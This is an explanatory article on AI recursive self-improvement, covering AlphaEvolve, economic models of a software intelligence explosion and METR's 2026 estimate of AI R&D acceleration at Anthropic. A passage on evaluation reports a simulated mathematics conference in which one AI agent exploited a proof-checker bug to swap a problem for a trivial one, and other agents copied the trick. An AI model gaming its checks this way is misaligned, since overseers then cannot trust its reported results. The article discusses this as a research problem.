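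AlphaEvolve also found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines. The rule recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing power, which would otherwise sit idle. In another test, AlphaEvolve achieved a 32% speedup in part of a model's attention calculation, which relates each token to the others. Human experts checked that this code was correct for all possible inputs.

AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, so Gemini helped speed up its own training. The speedup applied to later training runs, which Google's staff still had to plan and start. The Gemini models already running did not become more capable.

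By May 2026, Google was regularly using AlphaEvolve to help design its AI chips, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026). The next generation of those chips includes a circuit that AlphaEvolve designed. AlphaEvolve also found better rules for what to keep in a computer's fast memory in two days, which had previously taken people months. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. Google made AlphaEvolve generally available in July 2026, according to an update to a post by Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025).

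Meta has a similar system for writing kernels. In a case study, *KernelEvolve* (2025) reports that the system achieved speedups of 1.5 to 2 times on production workloads and cut development time from weeks to hours.

### Anthropic's training-code test

Anthropic gives each new Claude model it releases the same task. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3 times. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times. Anthropic estimates that a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to achieve a 4-times speedup.

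Because the task stayed the same, the results show that Claude became much better at optimizing code. They do not mean that Anthropic can train its models 52 times as fast. Anthropic warns that the speedup depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved. AlphaEvolve achieved a 23% speedup on the Gemini kernel, which experts had already tuned.

A fixed target also leaves out the work of choosing the target, which can be considerable when AlphaEvolve is used on a new problem. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of mathematical discovery with the system, found that experts spent many months working out which constraints and goals would guide it to valid solutions.

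The target may also differ from what people need. *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) notes that kernels tested on only a few input sizes often show smaller speedups in production. DeepMind tested on a separate set of matrix sizes, which guards against this problem only for sizes like those it collected.

Some research gives an AI system no score to improve until the work is finished. Salvaggio describes an experiment in which AI agents tackled research questions from unpublished papers and the papers' human authors graded the results. The agents handled the engineering but did not recognize when an approach had failed and they should start again. A speed test gives much clearer feedback because it shows directly whether a program is slow.

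Anthropic replies that transformative ideas come years apart and that most progress in between is incremental. Researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. If so, AI systems that are good at well-defined tasks could speed up much of AI research even if people kept choosing the goals.

### Designs, data and division of labor

The Darwin Gödel Machine and AlphaEvolve both improve code. Genewein and colleagues treat improving code as one of three routes to recursive improvement, each with a parallel in human history.

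The first route is better designs, including network architectures, training methods and chips. The human parallel is genetic evolution, but humans have had little control over their own genes. AI systems can edit their code quickly and precisely, so this route may matter much more for them.

The second route is data, which corresponds to human culture. This includes anything that saves later effort, such as a proof, a software tool or a note that an agent can look up. A model can also use a lot of computing power to search for a good answer, which a checker confirms, and the next model then learns to produce such answers with less searching. DeepMind's AlphaZero became superhuman at chess and Go this way while its basic design stayed the same.

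A model that trains on its own output needs checking or searching to improve that output first. Genewein and colleagues cite evidence that when models are repeatedly trained on their own unimproved output, progress stalls and the models can get worse. Salvaggio makes a similar objection to closed loops in general, comparing them to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker. Such a loop also needs new input from outside, because copies of one model tend to have the same ideas.

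The third route is division of labor. Genewein and colleagues point out that Einstein could not have worked out general relativity if he had also had to farm and hunt, however many books were available. If specialized agents do the same work with less computing power, their owner can use the freed computing power to run more agents, which allows further specialization. So far, groups of agents have gained mostly from working in parallel. Their specialization is often superficial, for example when copies of one general model receive different instructions.

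### Nobody can read the weights

Sotala wrote that a mind has to understand its own architecture well enough to know which modifications make sense. An agent can understand its scaffold this well because it is ordinary code, but not its weights, because nobody knows what each number does. The agent can train the network further or change the training method, but it has to run the training to find out what happens.

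Trial and selection takes much more time or computing power when each new version has to be trained. The Darwin Gödel Machine could test 80 new agents in about two weeks because they all used existing weights. If each had needed its own three-month training run, testing them one after another would have taken 20 years, and testing them at the same time would have needed 80 times as many chips as one run. Zhang, Hu and colleagues hope that later systems will rewrite their own training code, but they left this out because of the cost.

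Researchers can use small models for most trials, though some of the results may not carry over to large ones. They would need fewer trials if they understood the network better. If that understanding made one proposal in five useful, rather than one in a hundred, 14 trials would give the same chance of success as 300.

### Knowing whether a change is an improvement

A small gain in a model's capability is much harder to detect than a 1% gain in a kernel's speed, which a timer can measure. If two versions of a model each solve about half of the tasks on a test, a developer would need about 20,000 independent tasks for each version to tell a difference of one percentage point from chance, at two standard errors. Giving both versions the same tasks would reduce that number, but it would still be large. According to Genewein and colleagues, most gains in algorithmic efficiency have come from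 many small changes, so a system that can't detect small gains could miss much of the available progress.

A precise test can also measure the wrong thing. Zhang, Hu and colleagues assumed that an agent with higher scores on programming tests such as SWE-bench would be better at modifying itself. This was reasonable for a programming agent that edits its own code. But a good AI researcher also has to choose worthwhile questions, which SWE-bench doesn't test.

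A system that makes thousands of attempts will tend to find any flaw in its test. *ThetaEvolve* (2025), which describes a system similar to AlphaEvolve, notes that people must design by hand an evaluator that a model cannot exploit. Genewein and colleagues describe a simulated mathematics conference where agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly among the agents. Others tried to alert the organizers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop the cheating.

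Genewein and colleagues call the general difficulty the Evaluation Problem. A self-improving system needs frequent, reliable feedback on its general ability, even after it surpasses the people who would normally judge it. Without it, improvement may stall, or the system may get better at the test and worse at everything else.

One proposal is to have AI create new tests, for example by having one system set problems for another. Someone would still have to make sure that these tests measured general ability. Another option is to judge systems by their success at open-ended work such as scientific research. A narrow trick would be less likely to succeed at such work, but discoveries are rare, so it might take months to find out whether a system's last change to itself had helped.

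## Can AI keep speeding up its own improvement on fixed hardware?

An AI system that can tell which changes to its software are improvements can use each one to do more research on the same chips, so the next improvement may come sooner. But research also uses up the easiest ideas, so the next improvement may take more work. If the first effect is stronger, progress keeps accelerating without new chips or more people. Researchers call this a software intelligence explosion. If the second effect is stronger, progress jumps when AI takes over the research and then slows down.

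### The feedback loop in one equation

The research equation lets us compare the two effects:

dA/dt = δ R^λ A^(1−β)

Suppose AI systems do all the research, and let A measure algorithmic efficiency, the amount of useful AI work that a fixed amount of computing power yields. If C is the computing power that runs the AI researchers, research effort R equals C × A, since doubling either one doubles the number of researchers. Substituting this into the equation gives

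dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing by A gives the growth rate, δ C^λ A^(λ−β). The ratio λ/β, usually written r, measures the returns to software research. With C fixed, the growth rate rises as A rises if r is above 1 and falls if r is below 1.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) uses r for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β. This r and the ratio λ/β both have their threshold at 1, but they can differ elsewhere. For example, when λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, λ/β is 1.2 and Ord's r is 1.1.

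Under this equation, each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The table gives two cases in which the first doubling takes six months.

| | r = λ/β | First doubling | Second | Third | First ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 | 1.2 | 6 months | 5.6 months | 5.2 months | 45 months |
| λ = 0.6, β = 0.75 | 0.8 | 6 months | 6.7 months | 7.4 months | 100 months |

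Ten doublings are roughly a thousandfold improvement, and at a steady pace they would take 60 months. In the first case, the doubling times shrink at a regular rate and add up to about seven and a half years, at which point A becomes infinite. For most of that time the acceleration is mild, and the pace doubles only after the whole thousandfold improvement. The two cases would be hard to tell apart in the first year.

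In the equation, A is the amount of AI labor, so the equation doesn't describe growing intelligence. Ord calls the result a "labour explosion" and treats it as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making their successors smarter.

### Estimating r from human research

No company has yet run this loop without people, so economists estimate r from past research by humans. In the research equation, technology grows at a steady rate only if growth in research effort exactly offsets the growing difficulty of finding ideas. If technology grows at rate g_A and research effort at rate g_R, then βg_A = λg_R, so r = g_A/g_R. This makes r the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort.

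Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) collects estimates for several kinds of software, most of them by Epoch AI.

| Kind of software | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Learning to play games from less data | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

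The last figure, 4, is the roughest. It comes from dividing the 28% annual efficiency gain of a typical algorithm by the roughly 7% annual growth in American programming jobs and computer science degrees. Forethought considers image recognition the most relevant to modern AI, but even that estimate has a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4.

These estimates leave out some kinds of progress. Better scaffolds and prompts add to the gains from better training, and new software gives models new abilities as well as reducing the computing power needed for existing ones. Forethought guesses that each of these two kinds of progress could raise r by up to a factor of two, which gives a range of about 1 to 4. But computing power was growing quickly during the period the data cover, so researchers could run more experiments every year and look for easy ideas at scales nobody had tried. They could do neither on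 fixed hardware, so Forethought lowers the range to about 0.5 to 2.

Even with r below 1, progress could be fast for a while. Suppose software takes one month to double when AI first takes over all the research, and ignore the duplication penalty. With r at 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software still improves about thirtyfold in the first ten months. With r at 3, those four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

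### How fast and how far?

Davidson and Houlden turned this argument into a forecast. They added experiment compute to the loop and assumed that labor and compute can partly replace each other, with an elasticity of substitution of 1. If labor has a weight of α in research effort, r becomes λα/β. Their middle values are 0.6 for λ, 0.5 for α and 0.25 for β, so r is 1.2.

They reached 1.2 by starting from the image recognition estimate and adjusting it five times.

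| Reason for the adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also allows more capable models | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning, scaffolds and prompts bring further gains | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can't look for easy ideas at new scales of hardware | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

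The final value of r is above 1 only because of the first adjustment. Without it, the other four would bring r down to about 0.6. To justify it, Davidson and Houlden estimated how many extra copies a more capable model is worth. Small machine-learning experiments suggested multiplying r by 1.7, studies of human productivity suggested 2.5, and they chose 2.

Their simulation begins when AI systems take over a company's research. In their equations, having 30 AI systems for each human researcher multiplies the pace of software progress by 2.8, and having each one think 30 times as fast as a person multiplies it by another 5.5. Adding copies helps less than adding speed because the duplication penalty applies only to copies. Together the two changes give a speedup of about 15, and surveys of AI researchers imply figures from 10 to 28. Davidson and Houlden deliberately chose a lower central estimate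 of 8, with a range from 2 to 32.

Davidson and Houlden also had to guess how far software can improve. A person's brain performs perhaps 10²⁴ operations in 30 years of learning. If training the first fully capable AI researcher takes 10²⁸, matching human learning efficiency would be a ten-thousandfold improvement. Software could improve further still, because people learn from limited and badly organized material, and evolution may not have found the best learning method. Taking this into account, they put the limit between a million and 10¹⁶ times the efficiency of that first system. In the simulation, r falls steadily as software improves and reaches zero at the limit.

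They estimate about a 60% chance that software improvements alone would bring at least three years of ordinary AI progress within one year, and about a 20% chance of at least ten years' worth. They give about 40% and 10% for the same amounts within four months. For comparison, three years separated GPT-2 from ChatGPT.

With every input set to its middle value, the forecast comes almost entirely from the initial eightfold speedup. Davidson and Houlden estimate that software has recently doubled every three months, so the speedup shortens the doubling time to about 11 days. By their formula, the next eight doublings raise the pace by only about 16%. By then r has fallen below 1, and progress begins to slow. The first year brings about 26 doublings, compared with 32 if the pace had stayed at eight times the old one. Those 26 doublings equal six and a half years of software progress at the old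 pace, or a little over three years of overall progress, since Davidson and Houlden attribute half of past AI progress to software. The loop adds much more when r starts high and the limits are far away.

### Problems with the data

Later estimates of r also have weaknesses. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, which range from 1.2 to 1.9 across three areas of AI research. If r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would reach ten times today's within about a year and a half of full automation.

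But these estimates measure research effort by counting the papers published in each area, and areas borrow ideas from each other. For example, language models depend on residual connections, which let signals skip over layers of a network and came from work on image recognition. A count of papers on language leaves out that work. The true r is higher than the estimate if the missing research grew more slowly than the research in the data, and lower if it grew faster.

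These estimates also relate progress to total research effort, but an AI that improves itself on fixed hardware adds only labor. If labor has a weight of one third, as the salary-cost estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues would suggest, r falls to a third of its value, and the range of 1.2 to 1.9 becomes 0.4 to 0.6, too low for an explosion. This reduction may be too large if better software lets useful experiments run on less compute.

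Estimates of progress vary even more. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 1.5 to 10 a year. Staff at leading AI companies has grown about 2.4-fold a year. Dividing the growth rate of progress by that of staff gives an r of about 0.5 with the slowest estimate and 2.7 with the fastest.

### Why AI needs both more copies and new abilities

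In the simple loop, every improvement is equivalent to having more copies. Tadepalli instead separates improvements in efficiency from improvements in capability. Efficiency is how much research AI can do per unit of computing power on tasks it can already perform, so a model that writes better code with the same computing power has become more efficient. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can perform at all, and it rises when a model learns to design experiments for the first time.

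A company might have 1,000 human researchers and an AI that can do 90% of research tasks. If only efficiency improves, the company can run more and more copies of the AI on those tasks, but people still have to do the remaining 10%, which keeps total research effort below the 370-fold limit that Tadepalli's assumptions imply.

Now suppose that only capability improves. The company's AI does as much work as 9,000 people, and it learns one new task after another. The same chips have to cover all the new tasks, so each task gets less computing power. Even if the AI learns to do nearly everything, the company has the equivalent of at most 10,000 researchers. New ideas keep getting harder to find while the workforce stops growing, so progress slows.

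More copies cannot replace missing abilities, and new abilities do not add copies. Each kind of improvement therefore has its own version of r:

efficiency returns = λη/β

capability returns = λμ/((1 − σ)β)

When AI technology advances by 1%, efficiency rises by η percent and the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks by μ percent. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is σ. Acceleration can sustain itself only if both returns are above 1, and in the long run the smaller return determines how quickly progress accelerates.

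To estimate the efficiency returns, Tadepalli divided the growth rate of efficiency, 0.92 a year, by the growth rate of research staff, 0.86. These continuous rates correspond to multiplying by about 2.5 and 2.4 each year. The ratio is 1.07, barely above the threshold.

Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli used METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes 50% of the time. Since 2023, the best models' time horizon has doubled about every 131 days. An earlier analysis attributed 46% of its growth to better software and the rest to more computing power.

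To estimate how much research a longer time horizon automates, Tadepalli then fitted a curve to the lengths of 96 METR tasks and found that each doubling of the horizon would automate about 60% of the work that still needs people. This gives capability returns of 3.45, well above the threshold.

All of these inputs are uncertain, so Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different values. In 95% of them, the capability returns fell between 0.60 and 8.22 and the efficiency returns between 0.45 and 2.52.

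| Returns above 1 | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both, leading to an explosion | 49% |
| Capability only | 37% |
| Efficiency only | 7% |
| Neither | 7% |

The 49% figure reflects the ranges chosen for the inputs, and Tadepalli warns against reading it as the probability of an explosion because the data are too poor to support a precise estimate. The finding that efficiency is the more likely bottleneck is more robust, since efficiency had the lower returns in 80% of the simulations.

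Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs. When Tadepalli sorted the simulations by that rate, none of the slowest fifth exploded, compared with 85% of the fastest fifth. The baseline rate combines four estimates. In three of them, the computing power AI needs for the same performance falls by a factor of between 2.5 and 3.2 each year. The fourth excludes improvements whose benefit depends on how much computing power is used, which leaves a factor of only about 1.1 a year. At that rate the efficiency returns would be about 0.1. This is an extreme case, because existing large data centers would still benefit from methods that work best at large scale. But if many past gains came from moving to larger scales, progress on fixed hardware could be much slower than the historical rate.

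The capability estimate has weaknesses too. Ord notes that METR's tasks take people at most 16 hours, but Tadepalli's curve extends the pattern to projects lasting months, where no one has checked it. A model could also become perfectly reliable on such tasks, giving it an infinite time horizon, and still lack the creativity or the ability to learn on the job that research requires.

Tadepalli's model leaves out experiment compute, which may be one of the largest obstacles to an explosion and would make one less likely if included. The model also never reaches full automation, because people always keep some share of the tasks. If AI becomes much better than any human at choosing research directions, the model counts this only as greater efficiency at that one task. Some forecasters expect such superhuman judgment to drive an explosion, and allowing for it could make one more likely.

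### Is the loop strong enough today?

Tadepalli's conditions describe the long run, while Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. A gain in capability has to make AI research more productive, the extra research has to yield better algorithms, and those algorithms have to make the next model more capable. If the resulting gain is larger than the original one, progress accelerates without more people or chips.

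They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. By their calculation, the loop would sustain itself if each extra point made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the gain per point has been about 9% since coding agents appeared, which is below that threshold, but they see signs that it has been rising.

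The loop could also pass the threshold and then weaken. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a growth spurt. Suppose two processes each use half of the computing power needed to train a model, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced that process's computing needs to zero, training would still require half as much computing power as before, and the gains would stop there. Some parts of the software also have limited room to improve. For example, a program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed.

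An acceleration could be narrow as well as brief. AI might rapidly get better at finding faster algorithms, which it can test automatically, while improving much more slowly at other work. Chan and colleagues contrast AI research, where agents can try a change and see the result quickly, with biology, where progress may depend on slow and expensive experiments. Better algorithms would keep speeding up AI research without making AI equally good at biology.

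### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

When r is above 1, the simple equation implies that A becomes infinite on a definite date, so its graph approaches a vertical line, called an asymptote. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen literally, since some limit would stop it first. The asymptote also depends on the assumption that progress is proportional to a fixed power of A. With a slightly different equation, A can grow faster than any exponential without ever becoming infinite.

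Ord's main example is dA/dt = A log(A). This could describe a community of A researchers in which each member's contribution grows with the logarithm of the community's size, perhaps because members learn a little from each other. The logarithm of A then grows exponentially. If the logarithm doubled every year, A would go from 10 to 100, then to 10,000, then to 100 million. The growth rate rises without limit, but A remains finite at all times.

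If dA/dt = f(A), the time A takes to reach infinity is the integral of 1/f(A) from the present level of A to infinity. This integral is finite when f(A) is A^1.1, so the curve has a vertical asymptote, but it is infinite when f(A) is A log(A), so A never reaches infinity in finite time.

Rising growth rates therefore don't prove that an asymptote is coming. Suppose some measure of AI grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the pattern continues, growth will be faster than exponential, but the measure will never reach infinity. Measuring r over a short period can't settle the question either, because the integral depends on how progress would behave at every higher level of A.

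### Generation time

A continuous equation treats AI as improving at every instant, with each gain immediately speeding up the next. But in practice, a company has to design, train and test a new system before that system can help with research. Ord calls the time for one round of this cycle the generation time.

If every generation takes at least a month, no more than 12 fit into a year. Each adds a finite amount, so progress cannot become infinite within the year, however large the improvements are. Progress can reach a vertical asymptote, becoming infinite in a finite time, only if generation times shrink so quickly that infinitely many generations fit into that time. The improvements must also add up to an unlimited total, which they would even if each were the same size.

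In an example from Solomonoff's work, computer speeds double in two years, and AI researchers running on those computers do all the work. The second doubling then takes one year, the third takes six months, and all the later ones fit within four years of the start. If instead the second generation took half as long as the first, the third a third as long, the fourth a quarter as long, and so on, the total time would grow without limit. There would then be no asymptote, even though each generation was shorter than the last.

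Generation time differs from doubling time. If a generation takes three months and makes AI eight times as efficient, the doubling time is one month. If the next generation takes another three months and makes AI 64 times as efficient, the doubling time falls to two weeks. The doubling time could keep falling towards zero while every generation still took three months. Growth would then be faster than exponential, but efficiency would not become infinite in a finite time.

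Ord thinks generation times probably have a minimum. Suppose the first generation takes 12 months, each later one takes half as long as the last, down to a minimum of one month, and every generation doubles efficiency. The first four take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months. After that, efficiency doubles every month, growing about 4,000-fold a year, until the software approaches its limits. A minimum generation time would prevent an asymptote, but progress could still be fast. Ord adds that even a steady tenfold speedup, with no further acceleration, would bring a decade of progress every year.

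### How much could retraining slow the loop?

The minimum generation time depends on which part of the system changes. Ord's examples range from seconds for a new scaffold to months for better training and decades for a new way of making chips. The quick loops alone are unlikely to be enough. An agent that keeps rewriting its scaffold may improve for a while, but Ord expects it to stall if the underlying model stays the same.

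Training time could therefore limit how quickly AI improves itself. If a large model takes three months to train, and only a newly trained model can make the next big improvement, the loop can run at most four times a year. Forethought replies that AI researchers could fine-tune an existing model instead, or use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training. For example, if training became 30 times as efficient, a company could cut training time to a third and use the remaining tenfold gain to train a more capable model.

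In a variant of their simulation, Davidson and Houlden assumed that training has to take half as long whenever software progress becomes twice as fast. Halving training time uses up one doubling of software efficiency, so if the pace would otherwise double after every five doublings of efficiency, it now doubles after every six. This changed their forecasts by no more than two percentage points.

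The result depends on being able to keep shortening training. On the same chips, cutting a run from three months to one day requires a 90-fold gain in training efficiency. Davidson and Houlden think a millionfold or greater improvement is possible, but their estimate is for making better models with a fixed amount of training. They acknowledge that there may be much less room to reach the same ability with less training, because some minimum amount of computing must be necessary. An AI company could probably shorten today's training runs considerably, which would allow a period of rapid acceleration. After it reached the minimum, faster progress would have to come from larger improvements in each generation or from methods that don't require a new training run.

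## How much is AI speeding up AI research now?

Simulations of a software intelligence explosion start from the point when AI systems take over all of a company's research. No AI company is known to have reached that point, but researchers already give AI a large share of their work. Several measurements from 2026 show how much faster this makes them, though each measures something different.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

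The most detailed evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic let a METR team work inside the company from August 12 to October 29, 2026. The team was equal to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. The data included benchmark scores for unreleased models, but Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the team did not have unrestricted access to those models.

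METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true speedup were 1.3x or 3x.

The main public evidence on how much AI is speeding up AI research comes from a single index, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI). METR found that the score rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 (almost no acceleration) to 2.9.

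Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that including the latest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Someone who could see only Anthropic's public models might have concluded that one model was unusually good and that the trend was otherwise unchanged.

When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. A year at that rate brings about 17 months of progress at the old pace, compared with almost two years at 1.9. METR says the difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier figures are too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The benchmarks are also running out of hard questions, which makes recent progress harder to measure.

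Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the information could speed up other developers. Bot Mutiny lists what is missing, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of the bottlenecks that METR looked for. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment for much of the conclusion. METR discloses that one team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and that the group's criticism of the redactions could affect its future access to companies.

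Anthropic's own estimate was close to METR's. In August the company said in a public document that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version of the document gave a central estimate just below two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the models had by then crossed the company's early warning threshold.

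### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, it would have risen by roughly a fifth without AI's help. METR calls this judgment substantially uncertain, and its reasons are redacted. It thinks other factors probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

AI progress can speed up without AI doing more of the research. Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration in benchmark scores that seems to have begun when reasoning models were released in 2024. Scores rose faster because people had found a better way to train and use models.

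If AI really has doubled the pace of progress, it must have increased research labor by much more than a factor of two, as Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. (Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.) AI progress comes from better software and more training compute. If each used to contribute half and only software has accelerated, software progress must have tripled for the total to double. Cotra allows for a range of two to three. Software progress in turn depends on labor and experiment compute. If the two matter equally and only labor has increased, labor must have grown by the square of the software acceleration, or four- to ninefold. Faster progress also uses up easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labor. Cotra's final estimate is tenfold, though very uncertain, and Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff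 informally report a gain of about twelvefold.

This calculation assumes that experiment compute has not grown faster than before. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but training compute and experiment compute are different things. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers suddenly have more ideas ready to test has a strong incentive to give them more chips. Tadepalli uses a model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to

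(labor)^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45.

The table applies this formula to a tripling of software progress. Its last column starts with METR's 80% and counts only the part that comes from labor as AI's contribution.

| Extra growth in experiment compute | Labor increase needed | Share of the acceleration due to AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4 times | 80% |
| 2 times | 4.2 times | 57% |
| 3 times | 3 times | 44% |

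In the last row, compute has grown as much as labor, which is the case Tadepalli has in mind when putting AI's share below half. Anthropic's compute may have grown less than that, because extra chips are expensive or have to be taken from training and from serving customers. One could also credit AI with some of the extra compute, if the company bought it only because AI had given its researchers more to test. But another laboratory that got the same AI systems without the extra chips would speed up much less.

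### Code output and staff surveys

Anthropic published its own figures in June 2026. As of May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI.

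The 80% figure shows who wrote the code but doesn't measure how much research got done. An engineer may have spent an hour specifying and reviewing a program that Claude wrote in a minute. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code regardless of quality.

In a July 2026 note, a researcher at METR calculated how much a researcher's total output would rise if they produced eight times as much code. If coding used to take half of the researcher's time and AI helps with nothing else, total output in a standard economic model grows with the square root of code output, so it rises about 2.8-fold. If AI speeds up the most important code less than the rest, the gain is between 2.3-fold and 2.7-fold. Claude may also write more lines than a person would for the same purpose. If it writes 1.83 times as many, the note's rough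 estimate, the real increase in code is 4.4-fold and total output rises about 2.1-fold.

Surveys have a different weakness because people judge their own speed badly. In a 2025 trial, METR found that experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, although they believed the tools were making them faster. AI has improved a lot since then, so the slowdown is out of date, but people may still misjudge how much AI helps them. In May 2026 METR reviewed an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff and found it weak evidence, partly because of its small sample and how it framed the questions.

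Even an accurate report of speed can overstate the value of the work. In its survey of AI users, METR asked about speed and value separately, because AI leads people to do extra tasks that would not otherwise have been worth their time. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one kind of error in Anthropic's systems a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. Nobody would have spent that long on it, so the fixes were worth much less to the company than four years of an engineer's work. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* also proposes correcting for such low-value tasks. Anthropic partly corrected for them in its poll by asking only about projects that people would have worked on anyway, but it still expects that the true gain in March was somewhat below fourfold.

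Greenblatt's formula can put these figures on the same scale as METR's. The table assumes that experiment compute stays on its old trend and that software previously accounted for half of AI progress. It doesn't adjust for ideas getting harder to find.

| Evidence | Gain in research labor | Pace of software progress | Overall pace of AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code output, spring 2026 | 2.8 times | 1.8 times | 1.4 times |
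| Staff poll, March 2026 | 4 times | 2.1 times | 1.6 times |
| Informal staff reports, November 2026 | 12 times | 3.9 times | 2.5 times |

The results all fall within METR's range of 1.3 to 3. This agreement is only weak evidence that they are right, because the formula shrinks large differences in labor, so many wrong answers would also look plausible. The calculation does show that a report of twelvefold productivity and an estimate of doubled progress can both be true.

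### OpenAI's tokens and experiments

AI use at OpenAI has grown much faster than the number of experiments. According to Naam, who first discussed the comparison in a September 2026 essay, OpenAI used 124 times as many tokens per researcher as before but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments per researcher, so it used about 78 times as many tokens per experiment. If the number of experiments followed a power law in tokens, the exponent would be about 0.1, and ten times as many tokens would bring only 25% more experiments.

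Naam takes this as evidence of sharply diminishing returns. The figures show that tokens are a poor measure of research, but they are weaker evidence about the value of an extra AI researcher, because 124 times as many tokens does not mean 124 times as many researchers. A newer model may use far more tokens to reason about the same problem, and many of the tokens probably went into work such as writing and checking code.

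The number of experiments also depends on chips. If each researcher had a fixed supply of compute for experiments and all experiments used equal amounts, adding more agents could not increase the number. The agents might still help by choosing better experiments, but counting experiments would not show this. OpenAI could check by comparing how often experiments led to a useful improvement before and after the increase in tokens.

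### Tests of research judgment

An AI that writes most of a company's code may still be unable to do a research project from start to finish. Naam reports that OpenAI's models needed human help on much shorter research tasks than people had expected from coding benchmarks. At Anthropic, Claude can match or outperform skilled people at running a well-specified experiment but remains far behind them at choosing goals.

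This gap makes METR's estimate weak evidence that AI can already replace researchers. In the weak-supervision experiment, too, people chose the problem.

METR found a similar divide when it updated its tests in November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially. But when models designed new evaluations for AI systems, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, works best when a program can check each attempt. It is much harder to use for choosing a research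 direction, which may take months to prove right or wrong.

Models' judgment seems to be improving too. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, then asked various models what they would have done next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared each answer with the person's choice. It preferred the model's answer 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025, and 64% for the best of April 2026. Because Anthropic picked moments when people had chosen badly, the test doesn't show that Claude has better judgment than the researchers. The improvement over five months is more informative, although a judge from the same family of models may favor answers like its own.

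### What still holds automation back

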